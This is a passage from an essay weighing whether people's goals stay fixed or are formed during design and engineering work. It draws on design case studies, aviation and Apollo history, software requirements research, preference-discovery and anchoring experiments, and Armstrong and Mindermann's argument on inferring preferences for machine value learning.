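*Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* (Wiltschnig, Christensen and Ball, 2013) studied design teams in practice rather than designers working alone in a laboratory. It found that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly, that the team leader often started them, and that they were associated with expressions of uncertainty. That uncertainty is hard to interpret, because "I'm not sure about this hinge" could mean that the speaker doesn't know how the hinge will behave or doesn't know what they want from it. The leader's role is also hard to interpret, because a team's formulation of the problem can change when one member persuades the others or simply outranks them, even if what each person wants stays the same.

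Parsons and Shukla (2025), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, followed 11 expert designers of data visualizations. The designers spent about 90 minutes on a shared design challenge, kept a diary during one of their own professional projects, and then gave long interviews. They often changed their understanding of the problem after trying a solution, but for different reasons. One of them, Elena, changed only her means, using a set of small charts because her software could not produce the chart she had in mind.

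Sofia was working with data about deaths and first drew treemaps, which show quantities as nested rectangles. She found them "all too cold" because they did not put the focus on the people who had died, so she switched to a plot of individual points. She may have wanted a humane picture from the beginning, but she may well have had no view about how warm or cold a chart of deaths should be until she saw a cold one. If so, she settled an indeterminate detail of her goal.

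Lina's client wanted a dashboard that "shows polling locations and equity". The client had some ideas about what equity might mean, such as racial disparities or the time it takes to reach a polling place, but the goal was still very vague. Lina asked who would use the dashboard and what they needed, then reframed it as a tool to help legal organizations and community groups decide where new polling places should open. She also doubted that a map was the right format, but outside pressure led to one anyway. The client's goal seems to have been partly indeterminate, and Lina, as the designer, did much to make it definite. It's less clear that the client adopted her version as its own intention.

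A failed test can change a brief in more than one way. *Co-evolution and emergence in design* (Dorst, 2019) describes the design of a child seat for bicycles. In the late 1980s, new safety rules barred manufacturers from attaching these seats to the luggage rack. A design agency designed a seat that attached to the bicycle frame at three points. It looked secure when the bicycle stood still, but in dynamic tests with a load of 18 kg, the weight of a six-year-old, it bent the thin tubes beside the rear wheel on some bicycles.

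The agency first added criteria for the stability of the bicycle and seat together, and moved the lower attachment points closer to the wheel axle. These changes reflected a corrected belief. The designers had wanted a seat that did not bend bicycles, and had wrongly thought they had one.

The failure also started a wider discussion of how far a manufacturer is responsible for a child's safety throughout a product's life. The agency had designed the seat to last as long as one family was likely to need it. But families resell these seats, and a seat may stay in use for up to 20 years. The agency changed the brief in consultation with the manufacturer. It redesigned the attachment so that parents could see when it was wrong, and made critical parts more resistant to wear and weather.

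The bent tubes, though unrelated to the second-hand market, gave the agency a reason to reopen the brief. The agency then took on a responsibility that the safety rules did not require. This looks like a reweighted trade-off, with lasting safety now counting for more against cost. The manufacturer had presumably always wanted children to be safe and may not have thought about later owners. But that general wish does not determine how much to spend on protecting the fourth owner's child, so somebody had to decide. Dorst tells the story to illustrate his own theory, so the manufacturer's account would also be useful.

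### From pilots' wishes to stick force per g

American engineers spent 25 years on a slower revision of this kind, which Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian of technology, reconstructed in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In 1918, pilots could tell whether an aircraft handled well, but engineers could not turn their opinions into design targets. Engineers did not even know how stable an aircraft should be, since too little stability demands the pilot's constant attention and too much makes the aircraft sluggish to manoeuvre.

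Researchers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a government research agency, began measuring what pilots might be responding to, such as how far and how hard they had to move the control stick at different speeds. In the mid-1930s, the engineer Edward Warner consulted pilots and other engineers, then listed flying-quality requirements for a new Douglas airliner, the DC-4E. NACA then tested whether it could measure these qualities in flight and whether they matched pilots' opinions.

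One of the expected criteria turned out to be irrelevant. After a disturbance, an aircraft may rise and fall slowly for some time, gaining speed as it descends and losing speed as it climbs, a motion engineers call the phugoid. They had a well-developed theory of the phugoid, and Warner's list included a requirement for it. But in the NACA tests, its characteristics showed no relation to what pilots thought of an aircraft. The motion is so slow that pilots correct it without really noticing.

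A more useful measure was stick force per g, the extra force a pilot must apply for each additional g of acceleration in a turn or a pull-up. At 6 pounds per g, for example, going from level flight at 1 g into a 4 g pull-up takes 18 pounds of extra force. If the figure is too high, manoeuvring exhausts the pilot, and if it is too low, he may overload the wings by accident. In 1943, NACA published requirements by Robert Gilruth that included separate limits on this force for fighters and large aircraft. Designers could calculate the number in advance, and test pilots could check it.

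For the most part, the engineers in this history were making an unspoken aim explicit. Pilots already preferred some aircraft to others, and the engineers found quantities that tracked those preferences. When the engineers dropped the phugoid requirement, they corrected a belief about what pilots cared about. Both changes are consistent with the fixed-goal view.

The exact limits are less clear. A pilot who has flown only one type of aircraft may have no opinion about how many pounds per g are too many, and may form one after flying a few others. Aircraft also became much faster and heavier over those 25 years, and the pilots of 1943 were mostly not the pilots of 1918. A standard can change because new people apply it to new machines, even if no one changes their mind.

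### Apollo: a new plan for the same goal

In the Apollo programme, by contrast, the goal was on record before the engineers had a plan. In May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. This goal was specific enough that a change would have been obvious. If NASA had settled for flying around the Moon, it could not have claimed to be pursuing the same goal.

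NASA considered three main ways to land astronauts on the Moon. In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send a single spacecraft to the lunar surface, and the astronauts would return in it. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, several smaller rockets would carry spacecraft parts or fuel into orbit, and the assembled craft would fly to the Moon and land. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main craft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took astronauts to the surface and back.

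Many engineers disliked the third plan at first, because a failed rendezvous near the Moon would leave the astronauts with no way home. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, kept arguing for it because the lander would not have to carry the heat shield and fuel for the journey home to the surface and back. That would make the expedition light enough to launch on one Saturn V rocket. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre in Alabama, which had preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous, switched to supporting the plan in June 1962, and NASA announced its choice in July.

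The engineers had changed their beliefs about weight, risk and how long each plan would take, and they replaced the plan but kept the goal. After giving up direct ascent, they looked for another way to land, which supports this reading. Flint, in his wind-monitor story, did not look for another way to have a company. NASA had ordered the astronauts' main spacecraft in late 1961, before it knew how anyone would reach the surface, much as Bratman decided to fly home before working out how to get to the airport.

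The reasons for the Moon landing were less settled than the goal itself. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, NASA's administrator, James Webb, treated the landing as part of a broader effort to make the United States pre-eminent in space, while Kennedy insisted that it was the top priority. The following September, Kennedy suggested to the United Nations that the Americans and Soviets might go to the Moon together, which suggests that beating the Soviets there was not his only aim.

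In Apollo, a fairly specific target stayed fixed while people disagreed about its purpose. People who defend fixed goals usually expect the reverse, with the most general goal staying stable while more specific aims change. There were good reasons to keep Apollo's target, since a president had announced it, Congress had paid for it and thousands of contractors had planned around it. An engineer working on a prototype in her spare time has much less to stop her from changing her mind.

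### Software requirements

The requirements of a software project often change long after work has started. For *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (1988), Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed people from 17 large projects and examined three problems in detail: fluctuating and conflicting requirements, developers' thin knowledge of the field the software was for, and breakdowns in communication.

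Conflicting requirements can look like changing ones. Suppose the sales department wants a system that is quick to install and the security department wants one that is hard to break into. If the departments take turns getting their way, the specification will keep changing even though neither has changed its mind. In a large project, "what the customer wants" may not be what any one person intends.

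Recent figures do not separate the causes of requirement changes well enough to show whether people's intentions change. In *Corporate Requirement Culture in Development of a Large Scale Medical System*, DelSpina, Gilliam and colleagues (2018) examined eight revisions of a medical device specification with more than 1,000 requirements. They interviewed the directors of mechanical, software and systems engineering, and identified three possible sources of change: new leadership for the requirements, market strategy, and the way people wrote the requirements. A badly written requirement can change without any change in what the company wants. A new leader may bring different intentions without anyone having changed their mind. Market strategy comes closest to a change in the company's own goal, although the goal may have been higher profits all along.

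*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Daniel Méndez Fernández and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 228 companies in ten countries. About a third listed "moving targets" among their main problems. That category covers changes to goals, business processes and requirements, so the result shows that change is a common complaint but not how often goals changed.

Some researchers doubt that there is a complete specification to aim for. Shaw and Petre (2024), in *Design Spaces and How Software Designers Use Them*, argue that the set of possible design decisions is open-ended, which conflicts with the usual assumption that specifications are complete and static. They prefer to record what designers currently know, and how confidently, and to add to the record over time. They also note that designers often change which aspects of a design they are considering as their understanding grows.

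In one example, three teams designed a traffic signal simulator from the same brief, and each made a different decision about whether the signals belonged most closely to the roads, to the intersections, or to something connecting the two. The brief left this choice open, but the client might find that she cared about it if one of the options later made it hard to simulate a pedestrian crossing.

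Calling a wish a "requirement" can make it look more settled than it is. Rahul Mohanani, Paul Ralph and colleagues tested the effect of this label in *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity*. In two randomized experiments, with 42 and 34 participants, people created design concepts from a list of wishes for a piece of software. Some participants were given the wishes as "requirements" or "prioritized requirements", and others as "ideas". Those who received requirements produced designs that were less original on average, but more practical.

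The experiments show that the label on a wish affects how designers respond to it, so a stable specification is weak evidence of a stable goal. If an analyst records a customer's tentative suggestion as a requirement, the engineers may stop asking about it, and it may remain until the end of the project because no one gave the customer a reason to reconsider. The experiments do not show that anyone's goal changed, since the participants were working from other people's wishes and nobody asked those people what they thought.

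### Why these studies cannot count changes of goal

A revised formulation could reflect any of the five kinds of change, from a corrected belief to an abandoned goal. In most of these cases the people had just learned something, so a corrected belief is hard to rule out. The designers were also usually working on someone else's problem. When the third designer in the litter study took an interest in toilets, he asked to speak to the railway, because it was the railway's train. Flint was his own client for much of the work he describes, so his formulations may have been closer to his own goals than a hired designer's are.

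Researchers agree fairly well that co-evolution happens. Ball and Christensen (2019) counted it among the well-supported strategies in their review of the field, *Advancing an understanding of design cognition and design metacognition*. Dorst thinks it is probably beyond reasonable doubt that co-evolution can take place in design, but he found very little follow-up research. *Problem–solution co-evolution research in the DRS conference community (2001-2025)*, a review of research from Design Research Society conferences, covers sixteen papers.

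These samples are too small to show how often people's goals change. Even if we were certain that exactly one of the nine litter designers had formed a new goal, and the nine were a random sample of industrial designers, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 0.3% to 48%. They were not a random sample, and the researchers had chosen a task that called for interpretation. Parsons and Shukla say that they did not set out to measure how often designers reframe problems, and that their open-ended challenge may have encouraged reframing. Engineers doing routine work, which Shaw and Petre describe as solving familiar problems by reusing large parts of earlier designs, may have much less to revise.

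Researchers could learn more about goals from a different experiment. They could ask designers at the start which features they would trade for which others, then give everyone the same information sheets in different orders. Comparing the designers' priorities at the end would show whether the order had affected them, which Flint could not test on himself.

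## The case that a stable goal lies underneath

The engineering records contain many revised plans and briefs, but few revisions that clearly changed anyone's goal. A defender of the fixed-goal view has a ready explanation: people learn as they work, and learning how to get what you want is different from coming to want something else. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

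1. People's requests change because their beliefs change.
2. Behind each request stands a more general goal that the person hopes the request will serve.
3. That general goal stays constant while the requests change.
4. So a machine that observes enough of what the person says and does can, in principle, learn the goal.

If the argument is right, a machine that understood that Flint's goal was a wind monitor that stays upright could have suggested the sturdier frame before the first prototype fell over.

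The conclusion needs one more assumption. A goal could exist and stay constant without leaving enough evidence for anyone to identify it.

### Constant tastes and changing skills

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) made a bold version of this argument for economics. They proposed treating tastes as stable over time and the same for everyone, like the Rocky Mountains. When someone's behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for the explanation in prices or incomes, never in a change of tastes.

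To make this work, they redefine what people have tastes for. On their account, people use the goods they buy, along with time and skill, to produce what they ultimately want, such as enjoyment of music or social distinction. A household maximizes a function U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Z is one of these home-made products. U stays the same, but the cost of producing each Z can change.

Their main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker reply that listening builds skill, and a skilled listener gets more out of each hour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of Mozart, so each unit takes her 30 minutes. After a year of concerts she gets 6 units an hour, and each takes 10 minutes. She consumes more appreciation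 because each unit takes less time, as she might buy more apples when a good harvest lowers their price.

Stigler and Becker treat advertising the same way. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates new wants. Stigler and Becker say that it changes what buyers believe, correctly or incorrectly, they will get from a product. If an advertisement convinces someone that a necklace brings twice as much prestige as she had thought, the price of a unit of prestige halves for her, and she may buy the necklace without caring more about prestige than before. The sociologist Herbert Blumer thought that tastes in fashion usually start out vague and take shape through experience, which is close to the formed-goal view. Stigler and Becker answer that followers of fashion want distinction and buy this year's coat to get it.

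Flint's switch from a company to a hobby could fit this pattern even if he was never wrong about what running a company would be like. Perhaps building prototypes made him a better builder, which made an evening at the workbench more rewarding. His skill would then have changed without any change in his beliefs, so the first premise is too narrow, but a defender can simply widen it to include skills and circumstances.

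It is harder to say what would count as evidence against the theory. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask economists to judge it by its predictions. One prediction is that time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure if people's demand for appreciation responds strongly to its price. But nobody can observe units of appreciation, and an economist who chooses the home-made product after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything. Stigler and Becker themselves call their hypothesis "trivial" in one respect, since adopting it only means applying standard economic logic as widely as possible.

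Economists may find it useful to treat tastes as stable even if they are not, but someone building a machine to learn a person's goal needs the goal to exist. In the music example, the beginner must already have had a definite taste for music appreciation before her first concert, including how much of everything else she would give up for it, and the theory assumes that she did.

### Preferences that people discover

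The economist Charles Plott offered a more testable version, the *discovered preference hypothesis*, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to Sugden's summary in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024), each person has coherent preferences but may not act on them when a task is unfamiliar. With enough practice and incentive, people make considered choices that reflect their stable underlying preferences. Building prototypes could give an engineer this kind of practice.

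Some experiments support the idea that a stable preference lies beneath people's inconsistent choices. People usually demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, which is odd if they have one underlying value for it. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews several experiments in which this gap shrank as people repeated an auction. *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) cites a study of the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. Repetition made the inconsistency less common only when people received feedback, which is what we would expect if they were learning from it.

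Other inconsistencies are more persistent. In a *preference reversal*, someone chooses a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet puts a higher price on the gamble she turned down. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets, the gap between buying and selling prices faded, but preference reversal did not. People do learn to avoid preference reversals when experimenters repeatedly exploit them to take their money, and they continue to avoid them with new gambles. But people rarely lose money so directly for being inconsistent in ordinary markets, and those who have lost money this way may have learned only to give answers that nobody can exploit.

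Even a shrinking gap may have a cause other than people discovering what an object is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so with ten bidders the price is close to the top of the range. Loomes and colleagues describe an experiment with coffee mugs in which buyers in such auctions raised their offers over time and sellers lowered their demands. When the experimenters switched to ninth-price auctions, both trends reversed. If people had been discovering what a mug was worth to them, the auction rule should not have determined whether their offers and demands rose or fell. They seem to have adjusted them toward the prices they had just seen, which Loomes and colleagues call a *shaping effect*.

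Shaping is probably not the whole explanation. It was small in one series of auctions and disappeared when people had fuller information about the goods. Loomes and colleagues also designed their experiment to control for it, and the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank. These results support discovery for some valuations but count against it as a general account of what experience does.

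Experience can also leave errors in place. Suppose a mug is worth £5 to someone who bids £8. If the price is £7, she overpays and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £9, she doesn't get the mug and learns nothing about her mistake. An engineer similarly gets much better feedback on the prototypes she builds than on the ones she rejects at the sketching stage.

Delaney and colleagues simulated this problem with 646 people online. Participants spent a budget over 10 or 20 rounds on bread, which was worth 65 points a unit, and on fictional fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess until they bought some. Someone shown a guess of 55 for a 75-point fruit might keep buying bread and never learn that the fruit was worth more. Participants switched between options mostly in the early rounds, then settled into steadier choices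 without having learned every fruit's value.

Because the experimenters assigned the values, the study can't show that real preferences are fixed. It does show how a person with fixed preferences could appear to an observer. Early changes of mind aren't evidence against a fixed goal, and later stability may only mean that the person has stopped trying new things.

When an inconsistency survives practice, a defender of discovered preferences can say that people needed more practice or better incentives. In *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001) note that the hypothesis appears to protect the standard theory of rational choice from contrary evidence, and look for experiments that would be a fair test. Sugden recalls that in his group's tests, violations often persisted despite participants' repeated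 experience with real incentives.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott assumes people are rational underneath even when their behaviour does not show it. But he did not conclude that people have no underlying preferences. In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman discusses a theatregoer who arrives to find she has lost either her ticket or the same amount in cash. People are less willing to buy a ticket if they have lost the first one. Kahneman had observed informally that people who considered the lost ticket first and the lost cash second often switched to buying, while those who considered the cash first decided to buy and stuck with it.

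People therefore tended to reach the same answer in either order, which is good evidence that the order alone did not produce it. But Kahneman found no such agreement when he described policies in terms of lives saved or lives lost. People who noticed that they had given conflicting answers did not know which one to keep, and he accepted that the "true self" has no answer to some questions. Sugden doubts that people have such a true self at all. If Kahneman is right, an engineer might have a stable goal that settles some of her trade-offs but not others.

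John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argue that people are uncertain about their own values and learn about them, with feelings of reward serving as evidence. This view is closer to everyday experience, and it makes sense of Flint's remark that he *discovered* he did not really want a company. It also allows for mistakes, since a miserable week of pitching might mislead him about whether he would enjoy running a company.

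But the same week could have changed what he valued. If every new feeling counts as evidence about values he already had, no experience could count as changing them. Someone who believes a stable goal lies underneath has to say in advance what would count as a real change. Grief or a head injury might qualify, because either can change what a person enjoys without revealing anything about what she enjoyed before. Months of building prototypes are harder to classify.

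### How general can the goal be?

Flint rejected the higher goal "make money", but it would at least have been a useful one to give a machine. Suppose he can sell 200 monitors with a light frame at a profit of £30 each, or 150 with a heavy frame at £50 each. The first plan earns £6,000 and the second £7,500, so a machine given only these forecasts and the goal of making money would choose the heavy frame.

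Suppose there is also a satellite version with a 30% chance of earning £30,000 and a 70% chance of earning nothing. It would earn £9,000 on average, but Flint would probably earn nothing. The goal "make money" doesn't specify how much risk to take or whether he wants the money this year or in ten years. It also doesn't seem to have been Flint's goal, since he settled for a hobby.

"Have a good life" is much more likely to have remained his goal, but a machine couldn't use it to choose among the three designs. It would also have to know how much he values free evenings, money, useful work and the company of other paragliders, and how much of one he would give up for another. If we add those trade-offs to the goal, the machine can use it to choose a design. But then we can no longer assume that the goal never changes, because those trade-offs are what the two views disagree about. A person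 may reweight them, or may have no answer to some of them until a prototype forces her to choose.

Making the goal more general to protect it from change also tends to make it less useful to a machine. There are exceptions, such as Apollo, which kept a quite specific goal for years. But for an ordinary project, someone has to show that there is a goal detailed enough to guide decisions and stable enough to last the whole project.

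One goal that could stay constant and still apply to every decision is "whatever I would want if I knew more and thought longer", which philosophers call an idealized preference. Similarly, an instruction to buy whatever is on the shopping list can stay the same for thirty years while the list changes every week. A machine that has learned the goal still has to find out what the person would want in each case. If there is no fact about what the person would want after more thought, the goal leaves some decisions unsettled.

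The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that people have a fixed top-level goal. He was asking why many alignment researchers expect advanced AI systems to have one. He observed that human goals often change and that people often allow or even welcome this, whereas an agent devoted to one final goal would try to prevent it. The usual illustration of this resistance is a pill that would turn Gandhi into a murderer. Gandhi refuses it because he now cares about non-violence and can foresee what he would do after taking it.

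A defender of fixed goals can answer that people welcome only the changes that help them get what they already want. An engineer is happy to change her mind about the frame because of a prototype, but she would refuse a pill that made her stop caring whether paragliders crash. This answer is plausible for the frame, but less so for someone who takes up a craft or moves abroad partly in the hope of coming to care about new things.

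Some people who replied to nostalgebraist also argued that unstable goals tend to become stable. One reply describes a woman who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Her human and werewolf selves want different things and keep undoing each other's work, so each has a reason to restrain the other or agree on a compromise. Another reply argues that an agent can have large effects only if its actions work toward the same end. Both arguments give a capable agent reasons to settle on a goal, but they don't show that people have already done so, and the werewolf example assumes that the woman has not. An engineering team may need a steady goal throughout a project and still not form one until halfway through.

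### Any behaviour fits some goal

Any change in goals can also be described formally as one constant goal. A reward function can give a point for each step of a walk to work, and it can equally give points for pitching to funders in spring and for not pitching in autumn, without ever changing. If the fixed-goal view means only that some unchanging function fits what people do, it is true, but we learn nothing about people from it.

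A natural response is to choose the most sensible function, allowing for the fact that people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this is hard. They describe a person with two components. One is a reward function R, which says what she wants. The other is a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into a policy π, meaning what she would do in each situation:

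p(R) = π

The planner p contains all of her rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only her policy π and has to work out both p and her reward function R. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because we can always choose one that ignores R and produces π.

For example, suppose an engineer tests her software when she has time and skips the tests before a deadline. Each row of this table predicts that behaviour.

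| What she wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested software, always | Well when she has time, badly under pressure | Test before deadlines too |
| Tests when there is time, speed before a deadline | Always picks the best option | Skip the tests before deadlines |
| The exact opposite of the row above | Always picks the worst option | Skip tests when there is time, run them before deadlines |
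| Nothing | Follows her routine regardless | Has no reason to do anything |

Watching her for longer will not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. If a machine knows only her behaviour, then whatever it does, its choice will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits that behaviour.

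Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann find that this doesn't rule out the engineer who always picks the worst option. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Turning the second row into the third only requires two minus signs, one in front of the planner and one in front of the reward function, so the two explanations are almost equally simple, although they attribute opposite goals to her.

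The empty explanation in the last row does even better. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour. Suppose that takes 1,000 bits. The empty explanation needs 20 more to add that she wants nothing and acts this way regardless. A believable explanation instead has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how serious they are, which might take 300 bits beyond the first 1,000. If we halve an explanation's probability for each additional bit, the empty one is 2²⁸⁰ times as probable as the believable one.

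The numbers are invented, and this part of the argument is less certain. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that believable explanations are more complex, because human biases are intricate and people disagree about what counts as a mistake. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable explanation would have to include details like that.

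None of this shows that people lack fixed goals. The result assumes that a person has a reward function and concerns whether anyone could infer it. It doesn't challenge the third premise, but it does show that the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a constant goal may exist and still be impossible to learn from behaviour.

It is just as awkward for the formed-goal view. A policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, so Flint's whole year can be a single policy of pitching to funders until certain things happen and then stopping. A fixed goal with a change of belief would produce this policy, but so would a change of goal, or a fixed wish for a company with a loss of nerve. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by studying what he did.

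### What extra assumptions can do

People constantly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because the assumptions include ideas about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine with the right normative assumptions could rule out the possibility that an engineer always chooses the worst option, and then learn a good deal about her goals from what she does.

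The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option but sometimes slip. In one standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If the engineer runs her tests 80% of the time, she is four times as likely to run them as to skip them, so testing must be worth ln 4, or about 1.4 units, more to her than skipping. The machine can then use this definite value in new situations.

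But suppose she would test 95% of the time if she were calm, and panic causes most of the skipped tests. Then the difference is really ln 19, or about 2.9, and the machine has mistaken her panic for a preference. More data would make it more confident in the wrong answer. A designer can add panic to the model, as researchers have done for impatience and short-sighted planning, but must first decide that the panic is a mistake. The engineer might disagree and say that deadlines matter.

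Asking her helps a lot in practice, but the machine still needs assumptions about how far to trust her answers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions.

Another option is to look at how someone reasons as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, but he has been betting as if he has them. Alice calls, so she stays in and they compare hands. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and be taking his confident betting as a sign that he does. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

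If we could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, we might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. That would tell us what she wants if we knew which parts of the program represented the cards, Bob and winning. Identifying those parts in a human brain takes further assumptions. The notes an engineer writes during a project are a limited substitute for reading their thoughts.

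Assumptions like these can make the fixed-goal view informative again. A designer could assume, for instance, that a person's trade-offs between cost, safety and free time stay the same throughout a project, and that only her beliefs and skills change. This is specific enough to be wrong, and comparing her priorities at the start and the end would partly test it. But a machine built on this assumption will treat every change in her requests as evidence about a goal she already had. Its estimate of her goal therefore can't be evidence that the goal was there from the beginning, however well it predicts her next request.

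## The case that goals are formed during the work

An engineer designing a bicycle lamp knows that she wants it bright and wants the battery to last. She may have no idea how many hours of battery life she would give up for a lamp twice as bright. On the formed-goal view, she gets an answer by building and testing lamps, and a different week of testing might have given her a different answer. The argument has three premises:

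1. At the start, some details that matter to the person are indeterminate.
2. Experience during the work settles them.
3. How they are settled depends partly on the path, such as which facts or options she meets first.
4. So there was no complete goal to convey at the start.

The conclusion already follows from the first premise, because someone who has no answer to a question she cares about does not have a complete goal. But a defender of fixed goals will deny that premise and say that the engineer has an answer and hasn't found it yet. The point about paths is meant to answer this objection. If she could have settled on ten hours or four, depending on which lamp she happened to test first, and would have stood by either, it is hard to believe that one of those numbers was already her answer before she began testing.

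Nobody can rerun an engineer's project. Psychologists can put the same choice to many people, though, and vary only the path.

### When the question changes the answer

A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while choosing, rather than retrieving it from memory. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes this idea as a main theme of two decades of research on decisions. Simon et al. (2008) repeat a comparison from that research, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

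Much of the early evidence came from preference reversals. In the three experiments in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets. One bet in each pair had the better chance of winning, and the other had the bigger prize. The students chose one bet from each pair and later named a price for each bet separately. Those who had chosen the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

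In a made-up example, one bet offers an 80% chance of $4 and another a 20% chance of $16, so both pay $3.20 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downward. Someone who starts from $16 and stops too early will overprice the riskier bet. She has no reason to start from the prize when choosing between the two, so she may choose the safer bet despite having priced the riskier one higher. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

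Reversals make it hard to infer a person's goal from her answers. She might rank two lamps one way when asked which she prefers, and the other way when asked how much more she would pay for the brighter one. But reversals don't show that she has no underlying preference. Perhaps starting from the prize is a bad way to price a bet, and her choice between bets shows what she really wants.

### Prices from a social security number

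Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tried to show that people can lack any value for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard and Belgian chocolates. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. A number that influences a later judgment in this way is called an *anchor*.

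A student may not know what a keyboard is worth, so the next experiments used something people could judge for themselves. The researchers played 132 participants a 30-second high-pitched scream over headphones. They asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and asked the others the same question with 50 cents. Then everyone stated the lowest payment they would accept for further screams of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. After nine rounds, the gap between the groups had not narrowed. Yet both groups consistently asked for more when the noise was longer.

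Ariely and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary start can lead to orderly choices because people have a range of acceptable prices and no exact value within it. Suppose a customer would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A seller offers her the ordinary bottle for $25. Her range doesn't determine whether she should buy it, but she has to answer and happens to say yes. The rare bottle must now be worth more than $25 to her, because she knows it is better. Her first answer was arbitrary, but it limits all her later ones, so her tastes look consistent to an observer who arrives afterwards.

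A third experiment comes close to testing the effect of order, which Flint could not test on himself. Ninety students priced noises lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, some in that order and some in reverse. In the second round, everyone priced the same 300-second noise. Students who had started with the short noise asked for $5.56, while those who had started with the long one asked for $3.65. A later experiment exposed 44 students to anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in ascending or descending order. By the last round, both groups had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started with 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents against 45). If the students had treated the numbers as information and combined them properly, the order would not have affected their prices.

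Some of the participants' preferences were much more stable. Over 95% of the business students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. When the students in the third experiment ranked the noise against other nuisances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the anchor had no detectable effect on their ranking. So the experiments support the first premise mainly for one kind of detail, the rate at which people trade something for money. An engineer could be quite sure that she prefers a brighter lamp to a dimmer one, and an ugly lamp to a dim one, and still have no settled amount she would pay for brightness.

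*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. This would mean that the direction of a preference can be unsettled, as well as its strength.

### How the anchoring results have held up

Other researchers have had mixed results with anchoring. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the study of ordinary products in a laboratory, using computer-generated random numbers as anchors. In the original, the correlation between people's anchors and their prices was between 0.32 and 0.52 for every product. Among the 79 people whose selling prices Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. They found no reliable anchoring for buying prices either, and none at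 all for lotteries.

Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, tried to explain the difference. They found no detectable effect from running the study in a classroom or a laboratory, using social security numbers or numbers drawn from a deck of cards, or telling students it was a class activity or an experiment. Their results fell between the earlier ones, with correlations of 0.12 to 0.29 for the four products most like those in the original study. Comparing studies, they also found that anchors had a stronger effect when they covered more of the range of prices people would plausibly pay. This fits the idea of an acceptable range, since someone who would pay between $5 and $30 can easily turn down an offer at $90.

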